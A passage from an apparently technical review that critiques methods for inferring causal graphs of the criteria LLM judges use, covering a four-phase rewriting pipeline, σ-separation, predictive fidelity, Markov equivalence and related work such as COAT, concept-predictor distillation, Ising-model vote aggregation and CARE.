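where p is the density of a disturbance and f′ is the slope of f. Once b and d are fixed, each of the first four factors contains a or c but never both. The last factor arises because the loop stretches or compresses the effect of the disturbances, and it contains both. If f is a straight line, its slope is constant and the last factor has no effect. If f is curved, A and C remain dependent.

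*σ-separation* covers this case. Under this rule, fixing a variable that is not a collider blocks a path only if one of the variable's arrows on that path leads out of the loop. Fixing B and D therefore blocks no path within the ring, so the rule correctly does not imply that A and C are independent. In a graph without loops, the two rules are the same.

However, this refinement is probably unnecessary for the pipeline. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) lists several cases in which d-separation holds despite loops. One is when the variables take discrete values, as the pipeline's do, and the equations have a unique solution. D-separation probably holds in this case because discrete variables have no slopes, so the last factor in the formula above disappears and the probability of each combination is a product of four terms.

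Using σ-separation for attributes with discrete values could do some harm, because the algorithm assumes that every independence in the data comes from σ-separation. If four such attributes, A, B, C and D, formed a ring in that order, A and C would be independent given B and D, and the algorithm would count this as evidence against the ring. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Forré and Mooij compared the two rules on 300 simulated systems of five observed variables with continuous values and found little difference. Allowing loops at all made a much larger difference.

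A method can also allow loops without being able to detect them. Forré and Mooij prove that, when the data are purely observational, every graph with loops has a counterpart without loops that implies the same independences. Mooij and Claassen show that such data can rule out certain loops, but evidence for a loop in one of the pipeline's graphs would have to come from interventions.

### What the pipeline fixes in advance

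Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues impose three constraints on every graph. The text has only outgoing arrows, the verdict has only incoming arrows, and the text affects the verdict only through the attributes.

The constraint on the verdict means that every arrow between an attribute and the verdict points to the verdict. It also rules out halo effects by assumption. If a judge rates an answer as clearer because it already prefers that answer, the graph would still show clarity causing the verdict. The constraint is less useful for links between attributes. If length and completeness are related and only completeness is linked to the verdict, the tests can't determine which of the two affects the other.

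The text is a common cause of all the attributes, and the tests can't hold it constant because each text is different. If people who write about orange papayas usually also call them soft, softness and color will be related even if the model's reading of one never affects its reading of the other. Another reason for the rewriting in phase 3 is that it removes some of these associations, although the rewriting model introduces others.

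The chains could help here because each rewrite has a known target. The pipeline could compare what happens to completeness when the model changes length with what happens to length when it changes completeness. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) describes a general way to use such information, which is to combine data from different experiments and add variables that record the conditions under which each data point arose. Forré and Mooij's algorithm can also take results from separate interventions, and in their simulations it found more of the correct arrows as the number of interventions grew. But the pipeline gives the algorithm all the rewritten texts in one pool, and its only variables are the text, the attributes and the verdict, so the algorithm has no record of which attribute each rewrite was meant to change.

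Pooling also conflicts with an assumption behind the tests. Glymour and colleagues state PC's guarantees for independent samples from one distribution, but up to 55 of the pipeline's texts derive from the same original, and neighbors in a chain may differ by a single word. If the original is sarcastic, most of the texts derived from it probably are too. A test that treats them as 55 independent samples will overstate the strength of the evidence, and may support arrows that a fresh set of texts would not support.

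### One graph for each question

For diagnosis and film reviews, the researchers build one graph per model from the whole dataset. When the model judges answers, they build one for each question, because the criteria for a good answer change with the topic. They made 48 of these graphs for Gemini-2-Flash, 18 for Qwen3-14B and 10 for GPT-OSS-20b. The published attribute lists for this task cover food questions as a group, so the graphs for two food questions apparently differ more in their arrows than in their attributes.

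Separate graphs leave little data for each one, because each question comes with only one pair of answers. So before the chains begin, the pipeline adds a *coarse expansion*, which handles one attribute at a time. For example, if clarity favors one answer, the model rewrites the pair so that clarity favors the other. If clarity favors neither answer, the model writes two new versions of the pair, one in favor of each. Five attributes give at most ten new pairs.

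The coarse expansion has no acceptance test, so a rewrite can miss its target, as the example in its prompt does. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the judge chose a long, flowery sentence over "Paris," and the model has to make conciseness favor the chosen answer. The example cuts the chosen answer to 20 words and pads the rejected one to "The beautiful and historic Paris," which is still much shorter. Such failures do limited harm at this stage because the model annotates the texts again during the chains, and the graph uses those annotations rather than the intended changes.

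Because swapping the two answers often changed the verdict, the researchers run two chains for each pair, one with each answer first. If a judge strongly preferred whichever answer came first, using only one order might give almost every rewrite the same verdict, leaving little variation to analyze. With both orders, this preference favors each answer in half of the verdicts. If the original pair and all ten new ones start full chains, they produce at most 1,210 rewritten pairs.

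The two chains develop separately, however, so after the first few rewrites they no longer contain the same answers in opposite orders. After that, only the number of texts is balanced. Order is not a variable in the graph, so its effect stays in the verdict's disturbance term, U. The two chains help keep U unrelated to the attributes, but the verdicts still vary a lot in ways that no arrow in the graph can explain.

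## Do the recovered graphs show what the model relies on?

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested their graphs for *predictive fidelity*, which is how well the parents named by a graph predict each variable on held-out data, because nobody knows the true graph of a judge's criteria. If completeness and clarity are the verdict's only parents, nothing else helps predict the verdict once those two are known, and no set of attributes that leaves one of them out should predict it better than they do.

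In each of ten rounds, the researchers inferred a graph from a random 80% of the expanded data and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from its parents in that graph. They measured its accuracy on the other 20%, then fitted and tested a regression in the same way for every set of attributes that lacks at least one parent. The table gives the average accuracies and how often the parents ranked among the three most accurate sets. A set picked at random would do so about 12% of the time.

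| Task | Model | Parents | Average alternative | Parents in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Gemini-2-Flash | 0.67 | 0.61 | 100% |
| Diagnosis | Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.56 | 50% |
| Diagnosis | GPT-OSS-20b | 0.67 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Film reviews | Gemini-2-Flash | 0.80 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Film reviews | Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Film reviews | GPT-OSS-20b | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Answer comparison | Gemini-2-Flash | 0.79 | 0.74 | 57.5% |
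| Answer comparison | Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 64.4% |
| Answer comparison | GPT-OSS-20b | 0.83 | 0.78 | 53.0% |

Guessing would give 0.33 for the three diagnoses and 0.50 for the other two tasks. The parents beat the average alternative by 2 to 8 points in every row, but that average is easy to beat because it includes sets with a single attribute, and larger sets usually predict better. A comparison with sets of the same size would be fairer. The top-three rates are more informative, and all are well above 12%, but those for diagnosis and film reviews come from only ten rounds, so Qwen's 50% is five out of ten.

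The table contradicts an appendix to the paper, which states that alternative sets sometimes tie with the parents but never outperform them. In answer comparison, the parents missed the top three in 36% to 47% of cases, which is too often to be explained by a few isolated ties. In most of these cases, some set that lacked a parent predicted the verdict better. That doesn't prove the graphs wrong, because held-out accuracy is noisy and a logistic regression only adds up the parents' effects, so it can't represent a judge that rewards detail in clear answers but not in muddled ones.

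The judges' sensitivity to the order of the answers also limits how accurate any of these graphs can be. In the 30% or more of pairs where swapping the answers changed the verdict, predicting the same winner in both orders is right once and wrong once, so overall accuracy can't go much above 85%. If the rewritten pairs behave like the originals, the results for Gemini-2-Flash and GPT-OSS-20b are close to that limit. Qwen3-14B's 0.64 is far below it, so its five attributes probably miss much of what decides its verdicts.

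The researchers ran the same test on the attributes, predicting each one from its own parents. Predictions from the parents were 1 to 11 points more accurate than those from the average alternative, and the parents ranked in the top three 77% to 98% of the time. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because an attribute's parents are not always its best predictors. The best predictors of a variable are its *Markov blanket*, which *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) defines as its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The verdict has no children, so its blanket is just its parents, but an attribute usually has children, and a set that includes them can predict it better than its true parents do. A graph that wrongly turned those children into parents would then score higher than the correct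 graph.

### What each model named

The pipeline lets each model name its own attributes, and the lists differ more on some tasks than on others.

| Task | Gemini-2-Flash | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion, light sensitivity | the same four, systemic fatigue | the same four, fatigue |
| Film reviews | enjoyment, fulfilment, execution, sincerity, focus | enjoyment, audience appeal, expectation management, emotional impact, performance quality | enjoyment, recommendation, tone, audience engagement, overall quality |
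| Answers about food | directness, practicality, completeness, clarity, understanding | usefulness and practicality, clarity and specificity, relevance and focus, tone and professionalism, feasibility and realism | relevance, depth, specificity, "contextual", detail |

The agreement on diagnosis is unsurprising, because the patient descriptions are synthetic and their makers wrote these symptoms into them. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues take the differences on the other two tasks as a sign that the models rely on different reasoning. They also report that the arrows differ between models even on diagnosis, where the attributes are nearly the same.

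Both conclusions need a comparison between repeated runs of the same model, which the study lacks. The researchers extracted each list only once, so two lists from Gemini-2-Flash might differ from each other as much as the first differs from Qwen3-14B's. Some of the differences may also be only in naming, since "depth" and "detail" in one list could mean much the same as "completeness" in another.

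### Convergence and stability

The researchers checked whether the chains of rewrites had run long enough by comparing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with its two extremes. For every model and task, the divergence moved toward the extreme where new texts only repeat existing combinations of attributes. It moved fastest in answer comparison, where each graph covers a single question and the range of combinations is narrower.

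They then checked whether the arrows had stopped changing. At several stages of the expansion, they inferred ten graphs from random 80% samples, kept the arrows that appeared in at least five, and counted how many arrows differed from one stage to the next. According to the main text, this number dropped to zero. In the appendix, it dropped to zero for Gemini-2-Flash and Qwen3-14B but settled slightly above zero for GPT-OSS-20b. The check covered diagnosis and film reviews but none of the 76 graphs for answer comparison, so we don't know whether the graphs most relevant to LLM judges are stable.

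Even a count of zero differences between successive graphs is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the data at each stage include all the texts from earlier stages. Successive graphs will tend to agree as the new texts become a smaller share of the total. The vote also hides variation, because an arrow that appears in five of the ten graphs counts the same as one that appears in all ten. Getting the same arrows from another run of the whole pipeline on the same original texts would be stronger evidence.

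To test whether the rewriting helps, the researchers also fitted regressions to the full original data, to only the original texts that had started chains, and to those texts plus their rewrites. Averaged over diagnosis and film reviews, the regressions fitted to the data with rewrites were the most accurate for all three models, although some of Gemini-2-Flash's symptom predictions got worse. But the researchers had expanded the test set with the same rewriting procedure, which gave the regressions fitted to rewritten texts an advantage.

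### Two graphs with identical data

A graph could pass all of these tests and still have some arrows pointing the wrong way. In this made-up example of 1,000 answers, half are complete, clarity matches completeness in 80% of the 1,000, and the verdict is favorable for 90% of the complete answers and 20% of the incomplete ones.

| Completeness | Clarity | Answers | Favorable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
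| Present | Present | 400 | 360 |
| Present | Absent | 100 | 90 |
| Absent | Present | 100 | 20 |
| Absent | Absent | 400 | 80 |

As in the earlier example of length and completeness, two graphs can produce exactly these numbers:

clarity → completeness → verdict
clarity ← completeness → verdict

In the chain, an answer's clarity makes the judge more likely to find it complete, while in the fork, its completeness makes the judge more likely to find it clear.

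Predictive fidelity can't distinguish the two graphs. In both, completeness is the verdict's only parent, and it predicts 85% of the verdicts, while clarity alone predicts 71%. In each graph, one of these two attributes is also the parent of the other, and it predicts the other correctly 80% of the time.

The two graphs disagree about what would happen if someone forced clarity on or off in every answer. In the chain, completeness follows clarity 80% of the time. With clarity on, the share of favorable verdicts is

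0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

and with clarity off it is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

so clarity moves the verdict by 0.42. In the fork, completeness stays present in half of the answers whatever happens to clarity. The share is 0.55 in both cases, and clarity moves the verdict by 0. A writer who wants to know whether clearer answers would win more often gets opposite advice from two graphs that fit the data equally well.

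Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are *Markov equivalent*. Averin and colleagues use a chain and a fork like these to explain that no set of independence tests can tell such graphs apart. *Probability distributions with summary graph structure* (2010) makes the same point about goodness-of-fit tests. A third equivalent graph reverses both arrows of the chain, so the verdict affects completeness, which affects clarity. The pipeline excludes this graph only because the researchers ruled in advance that the verdict has no outgoing arrows.

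Forré and Mooij, who designed the algorithm, note that several graphs may fit equally well because the data may not identify the true one. Their confidence score for an arrow would be zero when the best graph without it fits as well as the best graph with it. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues do not discuss these scores, so a reader can't tell which arrows the data determined and which the algorithm could have drawn the other way. They state that their evaluation mainly tests immediate parents and doesn't directly verify longer chains. Hoffman's warning that a formula can match a clinician's verdicts without matching the reasoning therefore applies to these graphs too.

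### Other sources of links between attributes

Several features of the pipeline could also produce misleading arrows. The researchers acknowledge some of these limits. The other objections are inferences from the design, and nobody has measured how much they matter in practice.

The text is a common cause of every annotation, so two annotations can be correlated even when neither affects the other. Forré and Mooij's algorithm can draw a double-headed arrow for a hidden common cause, but Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues define their graphs with only single-headed arrows. If numbered steps make an answer seem both clearer and more complete, the graph could therefore show an arrow from clarity to completeness.

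The annotation itself may add more links. The published annotation prompt asks the model to label all the attributes in one reply, where a general impression can affect every label. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this halo effect in essay grading as the average correlation that remained between a judge's scores on five criteria after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and judge severity. When six inexpensive judges scored each criterion in a separate call instead, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop for five of the six.

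That test was exploratory, and a related comparison found no credible evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained human graders. Still, the test suggests that some links between attributes come from annotating them in the same call. Such a link could be a real effect of one label on the next without affecting the verdict, which the model gives in a separate call. Annotating each attribute separately, as Cao and colleagues did, should reduce the problem but would take up to five times as many calls.

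By contrast, limiting each rewrite to one or two side effects can hide most of a strong effect. Suppose making an answer more complete changes the judge's reading of clarity, practicality and directness, each independently with a probability of 80%.

| Limit on other changes | Rewrites that pass | Clarity changes among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% |
| Two | 49% | 59% |
| One | 10% | 31% |

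The retries probably make this worse, because a model that is given the reason its rewrite failed can avoid the natural side effect. The limit can also create dependence. In this example, the changes in clarity and practicality were independent, but with a limit of one, the two never change together in an accepted rewrite. Forré and Mooij's method assumes that the data were not selected this way. The researchers could measure the limit's effect by running the pipeline without it and comparing the graphs.

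### Labels that contain the verdict

An attribute's value is the class it supports, so a model could first classify a papaya as tasty and then label its softness and color {tasty} to match.

A model could pass the fidelity test even if it settled on a verdict before labeling the attributes. Suppose it labels five attributes this way, and each label agrees with the verdict in 70% of texts, independently of the others. A majority vote of the five labels then predicts the verdict 84% of the time, which equals the best result in the study. Smaller sets of labels average 74%. The graph would still show all five attributes affecting the verdict.

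As a precaution, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues left the verdict out of their annotation prompt for diagnosis and told the model to judge each symptom by how the patient describes it. In the rewriting prompt, they forbade the model to name or hint at a disease, which rules out rewrites such as "consistent with migraine". But the model that annotates the symptoms also gave the verdict, so it can easily reach that verdict again without seeing it.

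The precautions also look weaker in answer comparison. The prompt for the coarse expansion calls the two answers "Chosen" and "Rejected" and records each attribute's label in those terms. The paper prints only the medical version of the annotation prompt, but if the version for answer comparison uses the same names, the model has the verdict in its input when it assigns the labels.

Some attributes nearly restate the verdict. GPT-OSS-20b's list for film reviews includes "overall quality" and "recommendation", and a review that recommends a film is almost by definition positive. The diagnosis prompt bans symptoms that merely restate the disease. If the film-review prompt had a similar ban, it did not exclude these two attributes. GPT-OSS-20b also has the highest accuracy in the table on that task, 0.84, and some of that accuracy may come from parents that are near-synonyms of the verdict.

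Neutral labels would reduce the leakage. For diagnosis, the model could record whether a headache is throbbing or on one side of the head, without recording which disease that suggests. An arrow from headache to diagnosis would then reveal something about how the model diagnoses. With the current labels, such an arrow may show only that the model tends to diagnose migraine when it has already labeled the headache as evidence for migraine.

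### The same model in every role

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues list using a single model to annotate, rewrite and check as a limitation, because the model's assessments of its own work may not be faithful and errors can carry over from one phase to the next. They suggest human audits or agreement between several models as checks.

There is still good reason to have the model annotate its own texts, because the graph is supposed to show how this model reads an answer. If the model finds a muddled answer clear, "clear" is the right label, and a human annotator would correct an error that the graph should explain.

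The same argument doesn't apply to the rewriting. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, models edited the description of a house so that their own estimate of its price would cross $1.5 million. When the prompt didn't ask for small edits, o3 raised every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases where it had to increase the price. The pipeline's acceptance test catches edits that are too small, but it accepts exaggerated ones as long as the other labels don't change. The resulting graph might then describe how the model judges exaggerated versions of clear or practical answers.

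That study also retested every edit in a new conversation, so that the model's earlier prediction couldn't influence the new one. The pipeline's annotation prompt likewise leaves out earlier verdicts, but it presents several texts at once, so the label for one text may depend on the others in the batch.

Even accurate annotations might not describe what the model does when it judges, and the same doubt applies to JudgeProfile. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* uses the term *schematic adherence* for how well a judge's scores on separate criteria explain its overall verdict. In Feuer and colleagues' study, schematic adherence varied widely, even though each judge gave its scores and verdict in the same reply. The pipeline's annotations come from a different call than the verdict, so there is even less reason to assume that the two match.

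The prompts for the two calls also differ. The diagnosis prompt tells the model to answer "influenza" if no condition dominates, and the annotation prompt has no such rule. The model may therefore give a verdict of influenza for a description with few symptoms, even if none of them supports it. The verdict would then depend on the missing symptoms because of an explicit instruction rather than an implicit criterion.

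The researchers' main evidence that annotation and judging are related is that the parents predict the verdict. This shows that the labels carry information about the verdict, but the model could have produced the labels by working backwards from its conclusion.

### An experiment to separate the graphs

Changing clarity from outside would show whether the chain or the fork is right. An investigator could do so in four steps:

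1. Collect a few hundred new answers and have people, or a different model, write a clearer and a less clear version of each. Independent raters check that the content is the same.
2. Paraphrase each answer to a similar extent without changing its clarity, as Yang and colleagues recommend, to measure how much the judge reacts to any change of wording.
3. Get the judge's verdict on every version in one call and its reading of completeness in another, with labels that don't refer to the verdict.
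4. Keep every version in the analysis, however many of the judge's other readings change.

With the numbers from the example, the chain predicts that the clearer versions will seem complete 80% of the time and the less clear ones 20%, and that the rates of favorable verdicts will differ by 42 points. The fork predicts no difference in perceived completeness or verdicts. With only 100 answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference in verdicts would be about 6 or 7 points, so the experiment could easily distinguish the chain from the fork. It would also be cheap, since the extraction and expansion for Gemini-2-Flash cost about $540 in total.

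A rough version of this test could use the known targets of the existing rewrites, but it would need to include the rejected rewrites, because the limit on side effects removed many of the most important cases.

If the judge also rates the clearer versions as more complete, its assessment of clarity may have raised its assessment of completeness, or the new wording may have raised both separately. Editing the text can't distinguish these explanations, because any edit changes the wording. The investigator could instead leave the answer unchanged and add a note to the prompt saying that most readers found the answer clear. If the judge then rates the answer as more complete, the wording can't be the reason, but the judge may be responding to praise in general. Testing a second note that praises something unrelated to clarity, such as the answer's politeness, would help to rule that out.

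## What other dependency structures have been fitted to model judgements?

In a graph about restaurant reviews, an arrow from "service" to "overall impression" could mean that a model's judgement of the service affects its overall judgement, as in the graphs from the four-phase pipeline. In other structures that look much the same, the arrow could mean that bad service worsens a diner's experience, regardless of any model's judgement, or that a programmer built a new classifier that predicts the overall impression partly from the service. In some structures, the nodes are whole judges instead of attributes.

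### A graph that the model drafts

Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, aim to replace a large model with a cheaper one on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. The large model (the *teacher*) labels some texts, and a much smaller classifier (the *student*) learns from them. The labels alone don't show how the teacher reached them, so Yu and Zhao also prompt the teacher for a graph of intermediate attributes.

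Their teacher, LLaMA-3-70B, drafts the graph in one reply. It lists 30 to 100 yes-or-no attributes that a careful human annotator would check, placing each one after those it depends on. For each attribute, it also cites the earlier ones whose values would change how that attribute is judged. In the paper's restaurant example, the overall impression depends on the food and the service. The graph can't contain a loop because each attribute cites only earlier ones.

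Yu and Zhao then prune the draft in three steps:

1. If two attributes have nearly the same name, drop the later one.
2. Have the teacher annotate an initial sample of texts, and drop any attribute c for which H(c)/log 2 is above 0.95. H is *entropy*, the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen text has the attribute.
3. Keep a cited link between attributes A and B only if I(A; B | text) / min{H(A), H(B)} is above 0.15. I is *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B when the text is already known.

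On eight datasets, the teacher proposed 31 to 48 attributes, of which 5 to 19 survived. The third step rejected 28% to 40% of the links between the surviving attributes. Pruning can't add links, so the graph omits any link the teacher never cites. The teacher's list also determines the direction of every arrow.

Yu and Zhao describe the second step as removing attributes that the teacher can't annotate consistently, but its formula measures how evenly an attribute divides the texts. The result exceeds 0.95 whenever roughly 37% to 63% of texts have the attribute, however reliably the teacher recognizes it. If half of the reviews in a sample praise the food, this step drops "praises the food". It would keep an attribute that the teacher annotated by guessing at random, if 20% of the guesses were "yes". Measuring consistency would require the teacher to annotate the same texts at least twice.

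### What conditioning on the text achieves

The third step is meant to remove dependence that arises only because the text is a common cause of all the annotations. Suppose the teacher annotates a glowing review and a scathing review 100 times each. It marks the service as good in 90 runs for the glowing review and 10 for the scathing one, and marks the impression as good equally often, with the two labels independent within each review. Both labels are then "good" in 81 runs for the first review and 1 for the second, or 82 of the 200 runs. If the labels were also independent across the pooled runs, both would be "good" in only 50. The pooled data therefore show a strong dependence, but I(service; impression | text) is zero, so the step removes the link.

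If the teacher had instead marked the impression as good in exactly the runs where it marked the service as good, the two labels would still be dependent within each review. Because the text was the same in every run, the cause would have to be something that varied between runs, such as an effect of the service label on the impression label.

This calculation needs repeated annotations of the same text. Yu and Zhao describe only one annotation pass and don't explain how they estimate the conditional mutual information. If a teacher always gives the same labels to the same text, the text leaves no uncertainty about the labels, so the measure is zero for every link. Since most links passed, the test probably used a substitute for the full text, such as a compressed representation. Anything the substitute leaves out could still link two attributes.

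Even a perfect estimate would be hard to interpret, because the teacher annotates all the attributes in one reply and is instructed to annotate each one using the values it has already given that attribute's parents as context. A surviving link may show only that the teacher followed this instruction. The required format also puts the final label before the attribute values, so the written values can't have influenced the label.

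### How well the student does

The student has a small network for each attribute and one for the label. Each network reads the text and its parents' outputs. The table gives the student's accuracy when the teacher was limited to half the tokens (the units in which models process text) needed to label the full training set.

| Task | Attributes with links | Attributes without links | No attributes |
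|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 68.4% | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| Emotions in short texts (GoEmotions) | 31.9% | 30.8% | 30.0% |
| Stance toward a topic (SemEval) | 47.8% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| Deaths in hospital (MIMIC-III) | 89.3% | 86.1% | 84.0% |
| News topics (AG News) | 88.0% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 93.4% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 91.2% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
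| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | 95.6% | 94.7% | 94.0% |

The links added 0.7 to 3.6 percentage points. With a 20% budget, the full method also beat eight standard ways of choosing which texts to label. On each dataset, it scored 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than the best of them.

These results show that the graph is useful for training, but they give little evidence of how the teacher reaches its labels. Yu and Zhao measured accuracy against each dataset's own labels, so a student scores higher when it is right where the teacher is wrong. Agreement with the teacher would be a more relevant measure. They also didn't test a graph with the same number of links in random places, so some of the gain may come from giving each network more inputs. The label network also receives the text directly, so it can predict the label without using the attributes.

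Yu and Zhao prove that, when the links are correct, leaving them out makes a model worse at predicting the attributes and the label together. This loss equals the dependence that remains among the attributes once the text is known, so it is zero for a teacher that always labels the same text the same way. They say the proof doesn't cover accuracy on the label alone, and they attribute the links' benefit there to limited data and small networks.

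The arrows within the student are causal by construction. To decide which networks to retrain, Yu and Zhao therefore replace one network's output with the teacher's annotation, recompute everything downstream, and measure how much the label error falls. If the student misses a complaint about waiting times, correcting "service" also corrects "overall impression". This intervention shows what the student relies on, but the teacher could have reached the same label in another way.

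### Graphs of the world

A language model can also supply the attributes for a graph that doesn't describe a model. *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces COAT, a system for finding what is related to a given outcome, such as the star rating in a customer's review of apples. A language model reads reviews grouped by rating and proposes attributes such as size or sweetness. A model then scores every review on each attribute as −1, 0 or 1, and a causal discovery algorithm infers a graph.

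COAT next looks for attributes missing from the list. It groups the reviews by their attribute scores, finds the group whose ratings are hardest to predict, and asks the language model to propose new attributes based on examples from that group. It repeats these steps until the rating's Markov blanket stops changing or a set number of rounds is reached.

The resulting graph describes people who buy apples. The language model only names and measures the attributes, so replacing it with another competent model should not change an arrow between sweetness and rating. COAT would describe a judge only if an investigator replaced the ratings with the judge's verdicts. That could be worthwhile because COAT looks for verdicts that its list of attributes fails to explain, which the four-phase pipeline does not do. If a judge approved 95% of complete answers but only 50% of incomplete ones, COAT would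 show the language model incomplete answers and ask what separates the approved ones from the rest.

In a 2026 extension, Liu and colleagues also add attributes to settle the direction of arrows. This could help with the earlier example in which clarity → completeness → verdict and clarity ← completeness → verdict fit the same data. The investigator could add a third attribute, the use of examples, that directly affects only completeness. Clarity and examples should be unrelated if clarity affects completeness, but related if completeness affects clarity, because examples would then affect clarity through completeness. The test fails if anything else links clarity and examples, and in a judge's annotations the text itself often will.

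*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) builds a causal graph into a new predictor. It starts from *concept bottleneck models*, neural networks that predict readable attributes and then use them to predict the answer. Normally every attribute points directly to the answer, so a network that predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough" could suggest that treating the cough would lower the risk of cancer.

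To avoid this, De Felice and colleagues arrange the attributes according to how the world works. An algorithm infers as much of the graph as the data allow. A language model with access to relevant documents then chooses a direction for each remaining link or removes it, based on the most common of its ten answers. Finally, the network computes each variable from its parents in the graph.

A model is called *causally reliable* if its structure matches the mechanisms of whatever it predicts. An accurate graph of a judge may not match the mechanisms of what the judge evaluates, because a judge can infer a cause from its effect. For example, lung cancer causes coughing, but the graph of a judge that infers cancer from a cough needs an arrow from the cough to the verdict.

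Training a new network also replaces an existing judge without explaining it. Even for the new network, accuracy is poor evidence that the graph is correct. The network recalculates the weights on a variable's parents for every input, and De Felice and colleagues prove that this lets it approximate any function, whatever the graph. They don't claim to have found the true equations behind the data. An earlier method, DiConStruct, does attach a causal graph to an existing network's predictions, but they object that its outputs may not match that network's.

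### Judges as nodes

If several judges vote on the same texts, the pattern of agreement may contain information about what they have in common. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study this with yes-or-no votes from six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. An *Ising model*, which physicists first used for magnets, makes the probability of a set of votes, given the text's true label, proportional to

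exp(Σⱼ hⱼJⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Here Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. The term hⱼ describes judge j's own tendency to vote yes. The pairwise term Wⱼₖ, called a *coupling*, contributes only when judges j and k both vote yes.

If h₁ is 0 and all the other judges vote no, judge 1 votes yes half the time. If judge 2 then switches to yes and W₁₂ is 1.1, the odds that judge 1 votes yes rise by a factor of e^1.1, about 3, so it votes yes 75% of the time. If W₁₂ is 0, the two votes are independent given the true label and the other votes. The couplings therefore form a dependency graph of the judges.

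Balasubramanian and colleagues use the model to estimate the true labels from the votes alone. The couplings keep it from counting two judges that usually make the same mistakes as independent evidence. Its accuracy in determining whether a passage answered a question was 90%, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independent errors. The figures were 79% and 72% for toxic comments, and 68% and 61% for factual errors in summaries. In these tests, the couplings could differ between texts whose true label was yes and those whose true label was no. With the same couplings for both, accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower.

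Couplings that differ by label help because agreement between judges can be evidence of the label. In one of the paper's proofs, every judge votes yes half the time whatever the true label, so a single vote gives no information about it. But the judges agree with each other much more often when the label is yes, so with enough judges, their level of agreement identifies the label almost perfectly.

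The couplings are much less informative about criteria. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute them to shared training data, architectures, prompts and ways of failing. Two judges could be coupled because both reward long answers or because both find the same texts difficult, and the coupling would have the same value in either case.

A coupling between two judges isn't a reliable sign that they share a criterion. If both judge only by accuracy and make independent mistakes, their coupling is zero, because the true label explains why they agree. If one rewards length and the other rewards detail, their coupling will probably be positive even though their criteria differ, because longer answers tend to be more detailed. An investigator could instead fit the same formula to one judge's attribute readings, with attributes as the nodes. The couplings would then be about criteria, but many would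 arise only because the readings come from the same texts.

### Hidden factors that judges share

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many judges at once. They treat one factor as the true quality of the text and the others as confounders. For someone studying criteria, each confounder is an implicit criterion that several judges share.

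One version of CARE starts from the *precision matrix*, which is the inverse of the matrix of covariances between the judges' scores. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, a zero in this matrix means that two judges are independent given all the others. A negative entry means that their scores tend to rise together. Here is a made-up matrix for judges A, B, C and D, split into two parts:

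```
      measured              sparse part S          low-rank part L

  0.9 -0.1 -0.1 -0.1      1   0    0    0       0.1  0.1  0.1  0.1
 -0.1  0.9 -0.1 -0.1      0   1    0    0       0.1  0.1  0.1  0.1
 -0.1 -0.1  0.9 -0.4  =   0   0    1   -0.3  -  0.1  0.1  0.1  0.1
 -0.1 -0.1 -0.4  0.9      0   0   -0.3  1       0.1  0.1  0.1  0.1
```

The measured matrix links all six pairs of judges. The split explains these links more simply, using one direct link between C and D, perhaps because they belong to the same model family, and one hidden factor that affects all four judges equally. S is *sparse* because most of its entries are zero. L is *low-rank* because, with only one hidden factor, all its rows are multiples of a single row. Two hidden factors would make L the sum of two such matrices.

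CARE searches for the S and L that together best fit the measured matrix, while penalizing nonzero entries in S and the number and strength of the factors in L. This works because a widely shared factor changes many entries of the matrix, while a direct link changes few. A criterion that only C and D shared would therefore look like a direct link between them.

With two or more factors, L doesn't determine what the factors are. For example, if the factors are quality and verbosity, two different blends of them can produce the same L. Zhao and colleagues assume that the factors' patterns of influence on the judges are orthogonal (they don't overlap) and that the factors differ in strength. They then take the strongest factor to be quality.

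CARE separates quality from verbosity only by adding assumptions, so Shin and Sala's proof that scores alone may not distinguish the two still holds. The assumption that quality is the strongest factor held up on the four scoring datasets where CARE found more than one usable factor, since the strongest factor came closest to the reference scores on all four. However, in a simulation where the confounder dominated the judges' scores, the performance of this version of CARE fell toward chance. If every judge on a panel strongly rewarded a confident tone, CARE could label confidence as quality.

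To interpret the remaining factors, Zhao and colleagues use a weighted sum of the judges' scores to score each text on each factor, then correlate these factor scores with measurable features of the text. On Review-5K, a dataset from the peer review of a machine learning conference, the first confounder correlated at about 0.49 with length, −0.39 with average sentence length and −0.38 with reading difficulty. The second correlated at about −0.46 with length and between 0.28 and 0.29 with average sentence length and reading difficulty.

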